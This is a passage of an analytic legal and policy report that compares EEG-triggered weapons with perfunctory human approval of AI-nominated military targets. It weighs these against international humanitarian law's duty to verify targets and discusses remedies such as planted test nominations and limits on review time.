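The interface saves little time compared with a button. Marathe's participants typically pressed the button after 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. A classifier that stopped recording at half a second would save at most about a tenth of a second, and one that used a full second of EEG would be slower than the button. An implant with a clearer signal might do better.

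People may still recognise things that software misses, such as a half-hidden vehicle of an unfamiliar type. That is a good reason to have people look at images, but not to fire before they have thought about what they saw. An army that only wanted to shoot quickly would do better with an autonomous gun, which would not have to wait for a person's neural response. The army's main remaining reason to use a neural trigger might be legal, because it could claim that a human had selected every target.

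Koecke has two answers to the argument from speed. If the law forbids reactive weapons, the enemy is forbidden to use them too. And an army cannot use the pace of battle as an excuse if its own choice of weapons created that pace. These answers are weaker than the rest of her case, because the enemy may break the law or may have set the pace itself. But she hardly needs these answers if computers are faster anyway, because an army would then lose little speed by giving up reactive weapons.

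### Noll's dilemma

Noll asks whether the operator of a neural weapon can apply the law of war at all. He distinguishes noticing a possible threat from recognising its status, for example as a fighter or a civilian. The brain may notice a threat within 200 milliseconds, but he doubts that anyone can unconsciously recognise a lawful target that quickly.

Proportionality requires even more, because an attacker has to imagine civilian harm that has not happened yet and weigh it against military advantage, though the two share no common unit. Noll thinks nobody can write such judgments as a computer program. They depend on language, which is why armies have commanders discuss attacks with legal advisers.

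An army can therefore either have a superior consciously review each target before the weapon fires, which uses up the time gained, or let the weapon fire without a review, in which case nobody has applied the law. Noll also agrees with an earlier legal writer, Stephen White, that war crimes committed this way would be impossible to prosecute because the law requires criminal intent.

Koecke replies that soldiers in combat do not apply the law through discussion either. Proportionality allows a fairly broad margin of judgment and is largely a matter of common sense and good faith, so people might be able to assess it unconsciously, though she does not insist that they can. She objects that the soldier could not guide, predict or veto the result.

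Her reply succeeds against Noll's demand for language, since people often judge well without putting their reasons into words, but it does not justify the neural trigger. Even if a soldier's brain does weigh civilian harm unconsciously, the classifier does not detect that judgment, because engineers have fitted it to detect members of a category. A fighter holding a baby would presumably evoke the same response as a fighter standing alone, and so fire the gun, because both belong to the category "fighter".

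Noll also leaves out a third option, which is to apply the law beforehand through the kind of limits Wood defends. Noll rejects holding commanders responsible for what the operator does, because he thinks an operator whose brain merely supplies signals is not a subordinate who could commit a crime. That objection does not apply to a commander's own decision about where to use the weapon. But such limits might be enough only for the ship's gun, not for a vehicle in a town.

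### Searching faster

The dilemma hardly applies to image sorting, because sorting can save hours and review takes only part of the time saved. Noll himself reports that in 2011 the US Air Force had to process 1,500 hours of video a day and lacked the staff to do it.

Suppose an army took one frame from every ten seconds of that video. This would give 540,000 images, which operators could view in 15 hours at ten a second. If the computer flagged 5 percent of them and a reviewer spent thirty seconds on each, the total would be:

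15 hours of viewing + 27,000 × 30 seconds of review = 240 hours

That is less than a sixth of the time needed to watch everything, even though a person has consciously examined every flagged image. The estimate leaves out rest breaks and the targets that operators miss, and it assumes that nothing important happens between frames. Software that removed most of the empty frames first would save more time, and the EEG might then add little.

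Noll defines a neuroweapon as one that removes human consciousness from the process before an attack, so a sorting system in which a person takes a second look falls outside his definition. He still lists CT2WS among the military applications that concern him. His dilemma would apply to CT2WS only if an army dropped the second look or the reviewers stopped doing it properly.

### Faster intervention

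Speed could also help someone stop an attack. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers plans to fly armed drones alongside crewed fighter jets. If a drone's AI mistook an airliner for an enemy, the pilot might cancel the missile sooner through a neural interface than by hand, because reactions in the brain are typically faster than movements of the body.

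If the signal were used to stop shots, a false alarm would block a shot instead of firing one, although that could be fatal for a pilot under attack. The pilot would still have to notice that the aircraft was an airliner, and the computer would have to distinguish the pilot's alarm at the AI's mistake from alarm at an enemy.

Enemark nevertheless opposes these interfaces, because they would also send the AI's data straight into the pilot's brain. Pilots might then feel so closely joined to the AI that overriding it would no longer make sense to them. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) raise a similar concern in *Cyborg Soldiers*, that a person connected in this way is technically in the loop but may only be carrying out the AI's commands.

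This loss of moral agency is a prediction, not an experimental result. It is a serious reason to be careful with devices that write to the brain, but a weaker reason to object to a cap that only records. Enemark's other objection is that a captured pilot whose implant could still call in a drone would remain a threat, so the captors might kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. They might also harm other captured pilots whom they suspected of having implants.

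Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, ask how much a few seconds matter in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and labelled the report highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an error more likely and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Favaro and Schwarz doubt that Petrov would have questioned the warning if it had reached him through an implant and felt like his own judgment.

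Favaro and Schwarz estimate that the United States can launch land-based missiles within five minutes of a president's decision, so saving a few seconds would gain little. A system that read Petrov's P300 would probably have confirmed the attack, since the warning was the rare event he was watching for, and removing his hesitation might have started a war. Favaro and Schwarz see more promise in sensors that detect exhaustion, because missile crews have reported hallucinations during long alerts.

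### Sorting, passing on and firing

The six tests give different results for the three uses of neural confirmation:

| Test | Sorting with a second look | Label passed to another officer | Direct triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, if the reviewer uses other sources | Only if the officer looks beyond the label | No |
| Time | Yes, if the workload allows | Depends on the officer's workload | No |
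| Understanding | Yes, with training | Doubtful | Yes, with training |
| Power to refuse | Yes | The officer has it, the operator does not | Only by switching the weapon off |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes, through the reviewer | Only through the officer | Only to what the operator can see and is looking for |
| Predictability | Depends on the weapon used later | Depends on the weapon used later | Poor near civilians |

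Sorting images by brain response can meet the standards, but the reviewer provides the control, because the brain response only determines which images the reviewer sees. A reviewer who examined only the small cut-out that the operator saw might miss a family standing just beyond its edge, so the reviewer needs the whole scene and recent intelligence about it. An army also must not assume that unflagged images contain no civilians, because the operator was not looking for them.

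Lubell and Al-Khateeb argue that systems that alert soldiers to threats may need a weapons review, especially when their data could influence attacks. Their argument also makes sense for a sorting system. The system does not fire weapons, but the targets it finds may be attacked, and a person reviewing those targets may trust it too much if they do not know its error rates.

Passing the label to another officer is harder to defend. If the officer investigates the target using other sources, that investigation provides the control, and the label adds only some evidence about what an image showed. If the officer does not investigate, nobody has judged whether to attack. The operator may not know that the label will support a strike, and could not withdraw it if the man in the picture surrendered a minute later.

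Noll gives two reasons to expect officers to defer to the label. Neuroscience makes it seem objective, and officers know that their own thinking slows the system down. He also suggests that the officer who reviews the signals is really the operator, because only that person considers the whole situation. If so, he adds, a further superior might have to check the officer's decision. An army could attach the image, the operator's instructions and the error rate to each label. This would help the officer understand the label, but it would not reveal who the man is or who lives with him.

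Direct triggering against people does not meet the standards for information, time or the power to refuse. The soldier can switch the weapon off, but cannot refuse a particular target. The weapon might respond to a visible change, such as a man putting down his rifle when the soldier is looking for armed people, but not to anything off the screen. Testing might show that it wrongly fires at one unarmed person in twenty, but the soldier could not predict which one.

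A delay before firing would restore the soldier's power to refuse a particular shot. The soldier would still lack the missing information unless the delay were long enough for someone to consult other sources, which would amount to an ordinary second review. Firing without a veto is easiest to justify against targets such as missiles over empty sea, but an automatic gun could fire at those sooner without neural confirmation.

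## Whether perfunctory approval meets the standards, and how the two failures differ

On paper, an officer who approves machine-selected targets has nearly everything that a standard of human control could demand. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, summarises the American standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand a weapon system, intervene in it and override it. The approving officer can ask how the software works, open the file and remove the name. American policy may not require even this much, because Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, does not extend to software that recommends targets. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact.

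The six tests for a human confirmation give a worse result for what the officer actually does:

| Test | On paper | In a perfunctory approval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The officer may open the intelligence file | The officer consults nothing that could contradict the nomination |
| Time | Usually no fixed limit | Too little, or enough but unused |
| Understanding | Yes, with training | Doubtful if the officer never learns why the software chose someone |
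| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, but weaker under pressure from superiors |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes | Only to the attribute the officer checks |
| Predictability | Depends on the weapon | The officer may know what the bomb will do but not whom it will kill |

Some officers have time to review a target but don't use it, while others don't have enough time. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on recommendations from software that the commander "cannot fully audit". According to an article in Small Wars Journal, rubber-stamping leaves people legally responsible for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent. That complaint is fair for the commander with ninety seconds, but much weaker for an officer who had all afternoon to review the file and didn't open it.

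### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify targets but sets no minimum time, so a twenty-second approval is not unlawful merely because it was short. Law professor Michael Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but need far more effort to establish the status of someone who may be taking part in the war but is not fighting at that moment. Establishing the status of a man asleep at home requires that greater effort.

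In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) works out what the duty involves when software nominates people. He uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are accurate. An army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack. It then chooses a method and a set of features for sorting people into that class, sorts them, and finds the ones it has selected. A mistake at any of these stages can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty applies to them all. For example, lawyers may correctly classify a factory as a military objective, but their work is wasted if the pilots fly too high to tell it from similar civilian factories.

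According to Wolf, a reviewer approving a target can look at some of the underlying data and consider whether the nomination seems right, or can check a feature that the software has not used. Listening for a man's voice is the second kind of check, so it counts as a precaution, though a weak one.

Whether the law requires more than this depends on what is feasible. According to Wolf, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as slower work or missed fighters. On the invented list of 1,000 nominations, replacing the voice check with ten-minute reviews would prevent 50 wrong approvals. It would also take about 161 more hours, or one day's work for twenty officers, and the reviewers would wrongly reject 45 fighters. An army about to bomb people's homes could hardly argue that the extra work is excessive, though it might have a better case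 about the 45 fighters.

The answer depends on how accurate the list is. If only one nomination in 1,000 were wrong, the same reviews would take just as long and prevent less than one wrong approval. An army therefore cannot know which checks the law requires until it has measured how often its software is wrong. Wolf treats that measurement as the first possible precaution.

Commanders could also demand so many targets that careful checks become infeasible, then use that as an excuse for skipping them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects this excuse, because an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification has caused the shortage itself. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that the excuse may succeed anyway. If fast operations become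 normal, lawyers may start to judge a "reasonable" commander by that pace. Woodcock and Dorsey value friction in the process because it gives people room to doubt and verify.

Woodcock and Dorsey also cite an American ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, ten-minute reviews would require 167 people working at once, while twenty-second checks would require six. An army that plans its staffing around the shorter checks will later have too few people to do the longer reviews.

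### When somebody else does the checking

A quick approval may be harmless if other people verify the target. Schmitt argues in his Lieber Institute article that professional armies identify and verify targets in a series of steps, and that the reported twenty seconds concern only one of them. Israeli experts quoted in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) likewise say the software is used at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target. According to the IDF's official account (2024), an analyst examines the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's conclusion, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

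The law allows this division of labour. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari goes further and argues that the duty to verify doesn't require a human to do the work, let alone a single person. But his analysis also leaves people who choose a specific target in advance with no excuse for incomplete verification. Unlike the operator of a drone that finds a radar to attack on its own, they can complete every part of the duty before they send the weapon.

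Several checks are better than one only if they don't all miss the same mistakes. Suppose 100 wrong nominations go through three reviewers in turn, each of whom catches half of the mistakes they see. If the reviewers use different sources and their oversights are unrelated, about 12 mistakes get through. If they all read the same file and overlook the same things, 50 get through. If each assumes that another reviewer did the checking, all 100 get through.

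Some evidence suggests that later reviewers in Israel lacked the information they needed. A former senior military official quoted in the NZ Herald said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether analysts or AI had produced the intelligence, which made findings difficult to evaluate. An internal audit also found that some software for processing Arabic failed to interpret important slang. A commander who did not know that a translation came from this software would have had no particular reason to question it.

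Elliott, writing in Opinio Juris, estimates how much time the army's lawyers had to review each target. The IDF announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If ten lawyers were on duty at once, which Elliott considers generous, each had about seventeen minutes per target. He finds diligent review at that pace implausible. A former military lawyer replied in a comment that not every target needs a lawyer, because well-trained commanders can apply the rules themselves and ask when they are unsure.

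Seventeen minutes is longer than the review in the invented example, so the figure is not damning by itself. The bigger problem is that a lawyer can correctly advise that the army may attack a Hamas fighter and still have no way to know whether this particular man is one.

Earlier checks can also become outdated. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency discusses the kind of records behind the strike on the school at Minab. Internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, but according to the analyst, records went years without review, and leaders considered this acceptable. If this is right, an officer who trusted the earlier verification of such a target was relying on work that nobody had kept up to date. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) adds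 that commanders must assess the reliability of the software that filters their intelligence, and cannot satisfy the duty just by having a human decide.

An article in the legal journal JUSTICE concedes that the speed of machine suggestions can be seen as falling short of the duty to take precautions, but cites the IDF's approval procedures in response. A twenty-second approval would be lawful if the approver followed those procedures and made the feasible checks. Schmitt calls reports that analysts accepted the software's output without further assessment "especially troubling".

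### Capacity and exercise

An officer who leaves a file unopened can judge the target but does not. The brain response of a soldier connected to Koecke's reactive gun separates armed from unarmed people to some extent, but the soldier can neither weigh the attack nor refuse it when the gun fires.

Wood (2026) gives a reason to think the officer is still in control. He argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the weapon but uses that control with gross negligence. By that reasoning, the officer would also have control and misuse it. But Wood also says that people who defer to decision-support software "offload" their will to the machine and do not meaningfully control anything, even if they formally choose every strike. These claims are compatible only if "control" means having a capacity in the first case and exercising it in the second.

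The capacity to judge a target also comes in degrees. One officer may have a free afternoon, access to satellite images and a superior who accepts refusals. Another may have ninety seconds, and a third may have orders to approve every name. Only the first has the full capacity to judge. The sources on Lavender describe an intermediate case, in which the army apparently allowed officers to check but pressed them for more targets. Blaming such officers for failing to use their judgment excuses the commander who made it so difficult to use.

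The soldier, for their part, has some capacity before the shooting starts, and can leave the gun switched off near a crowded market.

### Two pairs of cases

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building. The file contains a recent photograph of children in the yard, but she does not open it. If she had, she would have refused at once. Now suppose a soldier with a reactive gun is looking for armed men when someone comes around a corner carrying a broom. His brain responds, the gun fires, and a second later he recognises the broom and disagrees with his own response.

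The officer and the soldier would both have spared their targets on reflection, but the officer never reflected and the soldier did so too late. Replacing each with someone more careful would save the building but probably not the man with the broom, because the gun fires before its user can reflect. The officer is to blame for her approval. The soldier may be to blame for switching on the gun near civilians, but hardly for how his brain responded to a broom.

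Her case, however, depends on the photograph. If the file had held only an outdated record, as at Minab, reading it would not have saved the building, because the ability to refuse is of little use to someone with no way to discover a reason to refuse.

Suppose that every target happens to be lawful. The officer approves forty names without looking, and all forty are fighters whom the army can attack without endangering anyone else. The soldier's gun fires at forty armed enemies, none of whom is surrendering. Neither the officer nor the soldier has harmed a civilian.

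The officer may still have broken the law, because Article 57 requires attackers to verify a target before they attack it, and a good result does not show that they did. She would have approved forty civilians just as readily. If 99.9 percent of the names on the list were right, the chance of forty correct names in a row would be about 96 percent. The result would therefore be evidence of the software's accuracy, but not that she had verified the targets.

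The soldier's brain did contribute something, since the gun would have held fire for many unarmed people. But it would probably have fired at a man who was raising his hands with a rifle still on his back. Both the soldier and the person who gave perfunctory approval were lucky that their targets were lawful, although the soldier needed less luck. Neither would have needed any if a commander had confined the attacks to an area where only lawful targets could appear, but then their confirmations would hardly have mattered.

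### Which is worse?

No one seems to have published a comparison of neural confirmation with perfunctory approval. Three possible positions extend arguments that people have made about other systems.

One view is that perfunctory approval and neural confirmation are equally inadequate because in both cases nobody considered whether to kill the person targeted, whatever the officer could have done or the soldier's brain detected. The campaign group Article 36 comes closest to this view. It argues that AI-driven targeting and autonomous weapons both threaten laws built around morally engaged human decisions. Extending that argument to a neural trigger is this report's own step, but a natural one, since the trigger leaves no time for such a decision.

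Neural confirmation and perfunctory approval may be equally empty as moral decisions, but they differ in ways that matter to civilians. A brain response can sometimes distinguish a person with a rifle from one without, while approving every name cannot. However, an officer who has been approving every name could start opening the files at any time.

A second position is that neural confirmation is worse, because it removes the capacity to judge. Koecke's demand for a veto and Wood's distinction between negligent control and no control both support this, but neither Koecke nor Wood compares the two failures. The best argument for this position is that people sometimes have doubts that no procedure anticipated. An officer who has carelessly approved a hundred names may still recognise the next as someone she knows, and stop. With neural confirmation, a soldier may recognise the target only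 after the gun has fired.

However, an officer's capacity for doubt may save very few people if the army discourages it for months. In the experiment by Marathe and colleagues, the classifier did not flag 61 percent of unarmed people. If most of a system's mistakes were similarly visible in a photograph, even a reactive trigger might spare more civilians than an officer who doubts a target once a year. This argument fails for a list of suspected fighters, because most mistakes in such a list are not visible in a photograph.

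The third position is that perfunctory approval is worse, because it adds no information and hides that fact. Two publications partly support this view. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that rubber-stamping slows an army down without making anyone safer, and that people maintain the fiction because it comforts them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop can create a "false sense of security" and points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make crashes more likely. Neither publication discusses brain signals, so the comparison with neural confirmation is again this report's own.

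On this view, an officer's perfunctory signature also does harm later in the process, because the next reviewer assumes that somebody has looked and checks less. A neural label would at least come from a device whose error rates an army could measure and print beside the label.

But a label that reads "confirmed by operator" could mislead the next reviewer in the same way. The Cipher Brief piece also concedes that a quick look catches some obvious errors, as the voice check did. And honesty would solve only part of the problem, because the soldier would still be unable to hold fire even if everyone knew exactly how a reactive gun worked.

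The second position is the most convincing for a weapon that fires at people, because improving the operator cannot correct the fault. The third position is right about evidence, because where mistakes are visible, a commander should learn more from a brain response than from the signature of someone who approves everything.

### Repairing a weak review

The second position seems to imply that perfunctory approval is easier to repair than a reactive gun. The repair is quicker but less durable. A commander can order officers to open the files the same day, without new equipment, but the next commander can undo this by demanding twice as many targets, and an outsider would see no difference in the signatures. Engineers can repair a reactive gun by making it wait for a button press, and an inspector can test whether it does, but this repair removes the neural trigger.

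One remedy for weak review is to have officers judge a target before they see the machine's answer. Wood argues that recommendations given first frame all the thinking that follows. The face-matching studies and Holbrook's simulated drone mission give this remedy only mixed support. It also needs adapting to a target list, because an officer who knows that the software nominated everyone on the list already knows its answer. An army could mix in files on people the software did not nominate, without telling the officers which files these are. Officers would sometimes mistake one of these people for a fighter, so the army would have to use their answers on these files only to test the officers and never to add names to the list.

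Planted false nominations test officers more directly. Airports already use a version of this, in which software adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage. There seems to be no published trial with target nominations, but the arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose an army hides five false nominations in a week's work:

- An officer who catches 70 percent of mistakes has about one chance in 400 of approving all five.
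- An officer who catches 20 percent would approve all five about a third of the time.
- An officer who approves everything would always do so.

Five planted targets are therefore enough to arouse strong suspicion, but too few to make fine distinctions between officers. They have to resemble the mistakes that matter. If all five were women, the officer who listened to voices would catch them all. The army would need a reliable way to withdraw approved plants before anyone acts on them. It should also invent the people in them, in case a withdrawal fails. Frequent plants might also help because reviewers who regularly find mistakes have more reason to keep looking.

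Minimum review times are easier to write into law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that have to react at once. The proposal draws partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers understand a traffic scene. According to ARI, people cannot grasp a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven.

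Those numbers do not transfer well to a target list, because a driver can see the traffic, while an officer may need a record from another database. ARI also claims that operators cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with its five-second minimum. The officer who spent twenty seconds on each name took four times that minimum, though ARI acknowledges that time is necessary but not sufficient.

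Limits on daily volume have no direct experimental support in targeting either, but unlike minimum times, they reduce harm even if the officer stays careless. On the invented list, an officer who only checks voices approves 80 civilians for every 1,000 nominations. At twenty seconds a name, that officer could get through 1,440 names in an eight-hour day and approve about 115 civilians. A limit of 48 names a day, enough for ten minutes each, would cut this to about four if the officer still only listened to voices, and to between one and two if the officer used the time for real reviews. The army would also approve far fewer fighters unless it assigned more reviewers, which Wolf counts as a military disadvantage when deciding what is feasible.

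An army can also reduce the number of mistakes its reviewers have to catch. In one of Wolf's illustrations, 99 percent of the people who match every feature in the software's profile are real targets, but only half of all real targets match every feature. Nominating only complete matches would therefore keep the list accurate but miss half the real targets. For an army with too few reviewers, that may be better than asking them to read faster.
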